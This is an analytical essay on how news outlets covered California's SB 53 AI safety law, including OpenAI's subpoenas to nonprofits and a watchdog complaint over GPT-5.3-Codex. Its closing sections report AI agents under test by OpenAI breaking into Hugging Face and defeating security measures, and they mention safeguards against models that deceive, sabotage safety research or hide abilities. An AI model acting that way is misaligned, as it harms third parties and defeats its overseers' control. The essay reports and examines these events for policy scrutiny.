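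Industry critics also focused heavily on the precedent SB 53 might set for other states. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* quotes Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, who called the precedent the law's biggest danger because startups could not cope with 50 sets of rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told Fortune that fears for startups were "overblown", since a tiny company cannot afford to train a model large enough to fall under the law. Woodside's answer does not address McCune's worry about what other states might do.

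Lima-Strong quotes McCune as granting that the law "includes some thoughtful provisions" for startups, before complaining that it regulates how companies develop the technology. Nolan's article in Fortune included his warning about squeezing out startups but omitted the concession, which made his firm seem wholly hostile to the law.

The Los Angeles Times was one of the few outlets to print an objection to the law's substance. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to spend time and money preparing for "hypothetical risks" at the expense of demonstrable harms. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is real could answer that argument, and Gutierrez's story would have been better if it had included such a reply.

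### Who opposed the law

News outlets disagreed about whether AI companies had opposed SB 53. The San Francisco Standard reported in its headline that Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the law, while KQED wrote that after the defeat of SB 1047 "other AI developers got behind Wiener's effort". GovTech described Meta and OpenAI as "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill", whereas Politico wrote that the two companies "did not publicly oppose" it.

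The Standard's version stems from events in the weeks before the legislature voted. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers satisfy state requirements by joining European or federal arrangements, and Meta had launched a super PAC to influence AI policy in California. NBC News quotes Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, warning that Sacramento's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation". Nolan also mentions several AI companies that lobbied against the bill but does not name them. Reporters had good grounds to think that large developers disliked what California was doing.

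Reading this as opposition to SB 53 requires a further inference. OpenAI's letter never mentioned the bill, though GovTech presented the letter as a warning about "the legislation". Meta's super PAC could threaten legislators' political futures by spending on elections, but it could not register a position on a bill. The super PAC is evidence of Meta's general attitude to state regulation. GovTech's phrase "most vocal" is the hardest to defend, because the companies had deliberately said little about SB 53 in public.

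A Senate floor analysis, with positions checked on September 9, lists eight other opponents, all trade or business groups. Neither it nor the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contains an objection from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

The Senate document omits Anthropic from the supporters, though the company had endorsed the bill a day earlier, and omits the Chamber of Progress from the opponents. It also lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opponents, while the Assembly committee recorded them as "oppose unless amended". KQED therefore had an official source for describing those two groups as opposed, though the Assembly's wording was more exact. Gutierrez described the California Chamber the same way.

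After the bill passed, some trade groups took a firmer position. Lima-Strong reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto it. He adds that some of the AI companies belonged to such groups, which most other reporters left out. Google and Meta belong to the computer association, but neither had opposed the bill in its own name.

KQED's story relies on statements made after Newsom signed the bill. Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". None of the signing stories discussed here includes a statement from Google about the law.

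OpenAI's praise was narrower than it sounded. It probably referred to a provision of SB 53 that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative way to comply if they are at least as strict. The provision resembles part of what OpenAI had requested in August, and could let companies avoid California's separate requirements. OpenAI did not mention the disclosures that most reporters had presented as the main part of the law. NBC News, Fortune and Tech Policy Press all quoted the statement without explaining the provision.

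KQED's phrase "got behind Wiener's effort" suggests that companies helped the bill along while its fate was uncertain, but the story's evidence is a statement that Meta issued after the outcome was settled. KQED also refers to more than one company, although it had already discussed Anthropic separately and Meta is the only other developer whose approval it quotes. NBC News reports that Meta had earlier signaled "soft support", which makes KQED's claim a little more plausible for that company. Including OpenAI would still be a stretch, and KQED's article gives no basis for including Google.

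KQED's headline phrase, "Tailored to meet tech industry tastes", is a fair, if pointed, summary of the changes to the bill, and is more accurate than the article's sentence about support. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides removing audits, legislators limited some reportable incidents to cases where harm had occurred, protected false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and kept the public from seeing risk assessments of models used only inside a company.

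Two other outlets also used the verb "tailored" but gave different explanations. Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener had tailored the law to win Newsom's support, and Politico reported that he had tailored it around the report by Newsom's experts. These explanations overlap, since Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill amid strong industry protests and his administration took part in the final negotiations. KQED's wording emphasizes the companies, and Politico's emphasizes the experts. A reader who saw only one of the three reports would have an incomplete idea of why the bill had changed.

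Ars Technica overstated KQED's point. Lawmakers had refused requests from the industry, which contradicts the headline of Edwards' *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (2025). In their joint letter, the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also wanted developers not to be responsible for models that outsiders had substantially modified, and objected to sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments every three months. The law kept this requirement, although companies can propose another reasonable schedule. SB 53 was much lighter than SB 1047, but large technology companies' associations still wanted it vetoed.

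The Standard's headline conveys better than KQED's claim the direction in which OpenAI, and probably Meta, had been pushing. But it is wrong about the companies' declared positions and weakest on Google. KQED is right that Meta welcomed the finished law, but it dates that welcome too early and attributes it to too many companies. Politico and Lima-Strong came closest to the record. Trade groups representing some large developers had fought the bill. Meta and OpenAI had neither publicly opposed nor openly championed it, and both made approving statements after Newsom signed it.

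The Verge wrote that most companies were at first "either publicly or privately against the bill". This may well be true, and it would explain why the public record contains so little direct opposition. But the article names no source for "most" and does not say which companies objected publicly and which privately, so readers cannot check the claim against the public record.

### "One of the strongest sets of regulations"

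The New York Times called SB 53 "one of the strongest sets of regulations in the nation". This could mean that the law was strong compared with other US rules on the safety of frontier models, but SB 53 was the first US law aimed specifically at that subject, so any binding rule would have ranked near the top. Most readers probably took the phrase to mean that the law was demanding, which is a different and weaker claim.

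The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it did not set particular standards for the disclosures. Supporters' arguments, reproduced in the Senate floor analysis, describe the requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Supporters had a reason to make the bill sound easy to comply with while they were trying to pass it, and opponents had a reason to make it sound burdensome. The committee had less at stake, and the bill's text supports its description.

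SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it, though repeated violations could add up. AP reported "a fine of $1 million per violation", omitting that this is the maximum, while the Los Angeles Times correctly wrote "up to $1 million". Nolan reported that Brundage and other policy experts considered the penalties weak, even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act. The California Chamber and its allies had called the same sum excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

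SB 53 does have some force. A large developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Politico pointed out that California requires companies to publish their safety plans, while the European law only requires them to send the plans to governments. Publication helps outside researchers. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe and justify what they remove, and keep the full version for five years.

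On this evidence, the phrase "one of the strongest" is defensible as a ranking, but it misleads readers about what companies must do. Calling SB 53 the "first" would have been safer. Newsom was later less impressed with the bill than his signing statement suggested. Americans for Responsible Innovation's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

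The technology site SiliconANGLE made a plainer error. Its story *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025) opens by describing developers as meeting "state-mandated safety standards", but the state left companies to write their own. Edwards was much more accurate when he wrote that the law stopped short of requiring actual safety testing. Bloomberg Law's opening was drier than either but more informative about the law's structure, explaining that the largest developers must disclose more than the others.

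Other mistakes came from older bill text. GovTech reported that SB 53 covered companies that had invested more than $100 million in a model, a threshold from SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) said that contractors would receive whistleblower protection, although legislators had removed contractors from the bill on September 5. A reporter who had followed SB 53 through the summer could easily have remembered the earlier version.

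AP and KQED also overstated what SB 53 does about public computing. AP wrote that the law "establishes a public cloud for researchers", and KQED wrote that it would create one. According to the official digest of the signed text, the law sets up a group to plan the service, called CalCompute, and the group dissolves after delivering a report due by January 2027. Even the planning depends on the legislature funding it. Politico correctly wrote that the law "lays the groundwork" for a state-run cluster.

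The New York Times made the most consequential mistake about whistleblowers, reporting that the law strengthens protections for employees "who warn the public" about dangers. The new clause protects eligible employees who report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. An employee who gave the same information to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws for protection.

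## OpenAI's subpoenas to supporters of SB 53

In August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode, an organization with three full-time employees that sponsored the bill, and from Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit over OpenAI's future, and they attracted wide attention only after Newsom had signed the bill.

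Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion to buy it. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment. It also said he had tried to enlist Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in the bid, though Malay Mail (2025) reported that Zuckerberg did not join. Encode had filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider advise the court. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments against turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that a competitor might be behind it.

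The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoenas in September. Calvin told the paper that the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* repeats the answer that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, gave the Standard. She said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", and in particular whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors.

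Other sites retold the Standard's report as part of a feud between billionaires. Gizmodo titled its version *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, and Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* refers to the company's "increasingly paranoid executives". This portrayal had some basis. OpenAI had suspected the chair of another nonprofit of ties to Musk because the chair's home belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. None of the three retellings mentions SB 53.

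On October 10, eleven days after the signing, Calvin published his own account in a thread on X. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had knocked as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and revealed that OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about the bill. That afternoon, Fortune published Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law …*, whose headline also reports the accusation of "intimidation tactics". Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, replied to Calvin that he had received a similar demand.

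### What OpenAI requested

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Calvin the same day. He attached the list of requests and invited people to judge it for themselves. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces all nine requests. The blog is hostile to OpenAI, but the text of the requests comes from the company.

| Request | Subject | Only as it concerns Musk or his supposed allies? |
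|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founding of Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Outside involvement in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI | Yes |
| 3 | Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Donations to Calvin or Encode | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | An open letter about OpenAI's restructuring | Yes |
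| 9 | Musk's February bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

The supposed allies in requests 2 and 3 were Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Request 7 covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53", including but not limited to messages about Musk's involvement. It would therefore have covered an email from Calvin to a legislator about the size of the fines, even if neither of them had ever mentioned Musk.

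Calvin wrote that OpenAI wanted his texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request does not name these groups, but its wording covers them. Goldman accurately wrote that the company asked for all of Calvin's private communications on SB 53. The Standard's September description of the subpoena, as thezvi quotes it, lists only material about Musk and Zuckerberg, so its readers could have pictured a much narrower demand.

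The breadth of OpenAI's subpoena to Encode mattered more than usual because SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Encode may well have heard from people inside OpenAI while working on the bill, and handing over its messages would have shown the company who they were.

Johnston's subpoena asked for the Midas Project's funders and for everything it had on OpenAI's governance. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), a long article in The Verge, the group had published a 50-page report on the company's history and collected more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter about its restructuring. The report drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. Kwon posted this subpoena too, and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53.

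By October 20, Field had counted at least seven nonprofits that said they had received subpoenas. One of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer requests about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. The groups had all criticized that plan. Only Encode's subpoena is known to have mentioned SB 53, although the headline of Field's article describes the recipients as nonprofits that had "lobbied to regulate OpenAI".

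### A deputy at the door

The Verge reported in an earlier headline that OpenAI "allegedly sent police" to the door of an advocate of AI regulation. One deputy had delivered papers in a civil lawsuit, but a reader could easily imagine officers investigating Calvin after a complaint from the company.

*Rule 45. Subpoena*, the federal rule as reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, lets a lawyer in a case issue and sign a subpoena without asking a judge first. Anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to the case may deliver it. The recipient has up to 14 days to object in writing, and after objecting need not hand over the disputed documents unless a court orders it. The lawyer must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense, and a court can penalize a lawyer who doesn't.

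The rule requires "delivering a copy to the named person" but, according to *“Delivering” a Subpoena* in the Texas Law Review, does not make clear how. Lawyers therefore have good reason to have the papers handed over in person. Musk's side also tried personal delivery. On the day of Calvin's thread, Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*, reported that process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge let Musk use Federal Express.

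Kwon said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, and that deputies often work part-time as process servers. He also said that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, "so it should not have been a surprise". Calvin had told the Standard about several days of strange calls, which is consistent with Kwon's account, but someone who had received such calls could still be alarmed when a deputy arrived at dinner.

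The Verge also misplaced its caution by using "allegedly", since neither side disputed that a deputy had come. They disagreed about why OpenAI wanted the documents. The word "sent" came from Calvin's thread, and it is only loosely accurate if a vendor chose the deputy. OpenAI seems to have had no general practice of using law officers, since the man who knocked at Johnston's home in Oklahoma worked for a private firm, Smoking Gun Investigations.

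Goldman quotes Johnston as saying that he "got a knock at my door", which suggests he was at home. Field's interview established that Johnston was in California at the time, that his roommate texted him about the visitor, and that the subpoenas eventually arrived by email. Johnston had compressed the story for a post on X.

### Kwon's explanation

Kwon mainly argued that Encode had brought the subpoena on itself. It was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, who in Kwon's view was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and it had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it odd for a safety organization to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He wrote that subpoenas were a routine way to find out, not an accusation of wrongdoing, and that Encode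 could say so if it had no relevant documents.

He denied that the subpoena was about regulation. He wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards. He added that the company had signed the European code of practice, was having US and British government institutes test its models, and had left its staff free to support SB 1047. In a later post he called the word "all" in request 7 standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. He said OpenAI had subpoenaed other groups because they had campaigned against the restructuring and it wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

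The claim about negotiation is plausible, because lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. But Kwon weakened his denial by writing that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53". His argument about the amicus brief also did not apply to the Midas Project, which had not filed one.

The two sides also disagree about what happened next. Calvin said that Encode had objected in writing and that OpenAI "never replied". Kwon said that the lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Calvin's side denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. He said that the period for gathering evidence had since closed.

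Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that the subpoenas were "routine". He wrote on X that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. He added that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Page was not a neutral expert, since he had worked with several of the groups on a letter against the restructuring. Field mentions no such connection for James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who also found it hard to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. He told Field that such an approach might suit a fight between two giant companies, but was "really oppressive" toward nonprofits.

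Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also suggested that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. That would explain the overbroad wording without any plan to hurt the bill. But Kwon defended the requests when he could have blamed the lawyers, which fits less well with this explanation.

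The most damaging criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote on X that he was possibly risking his career by saying that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He declined to give an opinion on SB 53. Goldman and Field both quoted him at length and made clear that he was speaking for himself.

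Goldman gave Kwon's suspicions about Encode's funding but left out his explanation of the deputy and his claim that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Field included the claim but not the explanation. The Decoder, the least prominent of these outlets, reported both in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, though it wrongly described the subpoenas as "evidence preservation". Krietzberg (2025) opened *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, in Puck, with Calvin's "nerve-racking experience", and the caption under Kwon's photograph said that he had "downplayed" the subpoenas. "Downplayed" implies that the matter was more serious than Kwon admitted, and readers see it before they read his reasons.

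### What the judge had said

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised OpenAI more broadly" for how it gathered evidence in the Musk case. The August criticism concerned a different part of the dispute. According to Quartz, the court had accepted on July 9 that Musk's bid was relevant to the first phase of the case, and OpenAI relied on that order to demand documents from Meta. Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's requests "expansive", which OpenAI's lawyers disputed.

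The judge sided with Musk on this point. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on August 29 that the court had blocked, for now, further requests about the bid and any part Meta played in it. According to Field, the judge reconsidered after seeing the scope of what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

This supports the view that OpenAI asked for too much in the case as a whole, and it bears directly on request 9. But it was not a ruling on whether the company could demand a nonprofit's messages about a state bill. Field quotes it in a passage about Johnston's subpoena, where a reader could easily mistake it for a ruling on the demands to nonprofits. OpenAI apparently never asked a court to enforce request 7 after Encode objected, so no judge had to decide whether it was proper. The lawsuit ended without settling the question,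 when a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

### Why the story spread in October

Calvin told Goldman that he had kept quiet about request 7 during negotiations over SB 53 because he did not want the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting" when its merits were more important. He decided to speak after Newsom signed it, partly because Chris Lehane of OpenAI had written on LinkedIn that the company "worked to improve" SB 53.

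Because of the delay, the story reporters had in September was about Musk, while by October they could write about a company demanding its critics' messages on a law that would regulate it. They also had much better material by then, with Calvin's vivid first-person account, the requests Kwon had published, and a senior employee's public criticism of his own company. Journalists could put the story together from X within hours, as Goldman did. None of this was available when the Standard was reporting, so its story may have spread less widely for reasons that had little to do with its quality.

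The October coverage made SB 53 look more contentious than it had in stories about the signing, when OpenAI called itself "pleased" with the law. This was partly a correction, since OpenAI had served the subpoenas during the negotiations, and Calvin had told the Standard that dealing with lawyers and reporters was taking up much of his time. If he had published request 7 in August, the bill would probably have drawn more public controversy before it passed. But neither Goldman nor Field gives an example of the subpoenas changing a vote or a clause.

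Field overstated OpenAI's position by writing that it "had publicly fought the legislation". The company had never formally opposed the bill, though Kwon understated its August letter to Newsom with the phrase "comments for harmonization". Goldman's account is better because it describes the letter's proposal and attributes to Calvin the argument that the proposal would have weakened the law.

The recipients disagreed about what reporters should focus on. Calvin told Goldman that reporters had not paid enough attention to how inappropriate OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 was. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which had also received a subpoena, told Field that even the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction" from the restructuring and what would happen to the nonprofit's charitable assets. Bell's emphasis fits most of the seven groups better, though Calvin's fits the one subpoena that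 asked about the bill.

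## Later reporting on how SB 53 works

The dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas kept SB 53 in the news, but readers learned little about the law from it. Few reporters checked what legislators had left in the bill or whether companies were obeying it. Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit local newsroom, did the most thorough reporting, publishing one long story in the week of the signing and another in December.

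### What legislators removed

Winshell's first story compared the signed law with its July draft and with the New York bill, which was then waiting for Hochul's decision. It covered the removal of audits, the smaller fines and the narrower duty to report stolen model weights. Thomas Woodside, whose organization had sponsored SB 53, told Winshell that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

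The story also reported a less-noticed weakness in the law, which lets companies black out trade secrets in their published safety plans but gives the state no authority to review what they hide. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted plans.

SB 53 fines large developers for breaking the law's own rules, not for causing a disaster. A developer can be fined, for example, for failing to report an incident or departing from its published framework. The story's figure of "$20,000 per life", which Winshell got by dividing the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 casualties, is therefore misleading. A company whose model caused 50 deaths might owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and filed its reports, though victims could still sue under other laws.

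At least one late change made the bill stricter for the companies. On September 5, legislators lowered the bill's threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to 50. Winshell mentioned this in his first story, but in his second he wrote that all of the bill's provisions had been weakened.

Winshell had less success finding out who wrote the changes. On September 17, four days after the final vote, Wiener told him that he could not recall many of the details. When Winshell asked Wiener's office who was involved in individual edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, named only broad groups, including the governor's office, tech companies, advocates and academics, but he did say that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance.

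Anthropic's help is relevant to David Sacks's accusation two weeks later that the company was shaping regulation to suit itself. It means Anthropic had some part in the bill beyond endorsing it, but not necessarily that it asked for any of the cuts, since technical assistance could mean anything from correcting a definition to proposing a clause. Winshell later requested legislative records that might have settled the matter. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption.

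### Who counts as a whistleblower

The second story, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), appeared on December 29. Its main finding is that the law's whistleblower protections cover only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Newsom's expert group had also recommended protecting contractors and other third parties.

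Analyses by California State Assembly staff support this. Their summary of the summer draft mentions contractors, but their September summary does not. Winshell's story therefore corrects the impression KQED and others gave that the law protects AI whistleblowers in general.

His second claim is weaker. He wrote that employees are protected only if the problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. According to a table in the story, SB 53 does not protect warnings given before harm occurs. But the same table lists a predicted catastrophe and a violation of the law among the things an employee may report, and neither requires anyone to have been hurt.

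The mistake probably comes from combining two parts of the law. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. That list determines what companies must report and which employees the new section covers. Under the section's separate test for what those employees may report, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told Winshell that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to qualify. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, but an employee doesn't have to prove that one will happen.

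At a press event on November 10, Winshell asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who raised concerns before any harm. "I think it would be before or after," Wiener said. Winshell thought the answer suggested that Wiener was unfamiliar with his own bill. Wiener did sound unsure, but he was right about catastrophic risks and violations of the law. He was wrong only if he meant that the new section also covers smaller dangers.

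Wiener called the protection "a very bold new step" because it covered unsafe practices that might not be illegal, and Winshell had better grounds for disputing this claim. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and with California's health care law. All of them already protected workers who reported dangers that broke no law, and covered more people than SB 53.

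The clearest public explanation of why the protection was narrowed came in an interview with Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which had sponsored the law and had good reason to defend it. He said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing confidential information, and he defended the narrower wording as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Readers who knew Encode from its public clash with OpenAI two months earlier might not have expected it to defend a concession to AI companies.

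Other writers were less critical of the whistleblower section. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), published in Tech Policy Press, also criticized the section but credited it with protecting internal reports and making employers post notice of workers' rights. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) rated the protection "relatively good" and gave improving it a low priority.

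LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, identified problems that Winshell's story did not stress. An employer that violates the whistleblower protections faces a penalty of only $10,000. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to step in if an employee reports a serious danger but the company has broken no law, so even a fully protected warning might lead to no action.

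The investigation seems to have had little effect on other newsrooms. The Bay Area radio station KALW interviewed Winshell for *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (KALW, 2026) on March 9, more than two months later. A grant for AI journalism supported his reporting, which may help explain why a small local newsroom could spend months on a clause that larger ones summarized in half a sentence.

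### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On February 10, 2026, Fortune published *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The watchdog, the Midas Project, made the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released the week before.

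The accusation depends on OpenAI's own safety document, the Preparedness Framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, which means it might help someone do serious damage through hacking. For models at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so such a release could violate state law.

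OpenAI replied that the promise did not apply. In the safety report it released with the model, it said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

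OpenAI's defense works only if the framework exempts some models with high cybersecurity risk from the safeguards based on their autonomy, and if this model qualifies for the exemption. If the framework requires the safeguards for every model with high cybersecurity risk, the model's autonomy is irrelevant. Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

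If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute is over whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's conclusion less obvious but does not disprove it, because the benchmarks may not measure what the framework means by autonomy.

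The timing of the explanation also matters, though the Fortune story does not go into this. If the safety report narrowed the framework's promise, OpenAI was changing its framework just when the old wording became inconvenient, and SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes may have applied. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the report only explained what the framework had always meant.

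Outside auditors could have helped with both steps, but even the July draft of SB 53 would not have required them until 2030. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought breaking SB 53 would be particularly embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it, and be honest about it.

Nolan explained the dispute well and treated both sides fairly, but said too little about the critics. Nolan introduced Calvin's comment as an example of what "some safety researchers" thought, but Calvin is a lawyer. Encode had sponsored the law, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both him and Johnston's group the year before. Readers should have known that OpenAI's two named critics had recently fought publicly with the company, though none of this makes their argument wrong.

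Fortune revised the story on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. Both changes were improvements, because nobody had established a violation. Fortune still warned of "millions of dollars in fines", which would require more than one violation, because the maximum fine for each is $1 million.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has apparently taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Reporters have few ways to check what happens in private because, according to the bill digest that CalMatters reproduces, whistleblowers' reports to the state and companies' incident reports are both confidential.

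### Audits and a "kill switch"

SB 53 returned to the news indirectly after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), which cites both incidents of AI agents defeating security measures and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons.

The order describes SB 53 as having set "baseline requirements for deploying safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence". That is too generous, since SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass a safety test before release. The order suggests that Newsom wanted more than the law provided. According to Moses's summary, Newsom told state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditors and to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, shutdown measures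 and wider incident reporting. Neither of those laws requires developers to be audited.

News outlets led with the shutdown measures. *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026), from Fox Business, made the idea sound closer to law than it was, when agencies still had to make recommendations. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026), from the local site MyNewsLA, was more careful and reported that companies "could face" such requirements.

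In CalMatters, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in its summary that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years before. The San Diego station KPBS reprinted the story as *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026), with "after rejecting tougher law" at the end of the headline. Both versions compared the order with SB 1047 rather than the law in force. The comparison was reasonable because SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown requirement.

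Policy researchers gave SB 53 a warmer review. On November 10, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which calls the law a "critical first step". The paper says California still needs better outside evaluation of models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates its own development. It also says the law's approach gives the government the power to verify companies' claims. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the redactions the state cannot review and the audits legislators removed.

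The authors were well informed but close to the subject. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and journalists who quote its conclusion should disclose them too.

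### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites two older bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance, on its first page. Its introduction does not name SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, even though this looked like the kind of case that law was passed for.

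SB 53 could still matter to the case because California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, and the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. In the complaint's introduction, however, this allegation supports a claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

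The older laws offer the state some advantages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows much larger fines per violation, but fines are the only remedy it provides for breaches of a developer's main duties.

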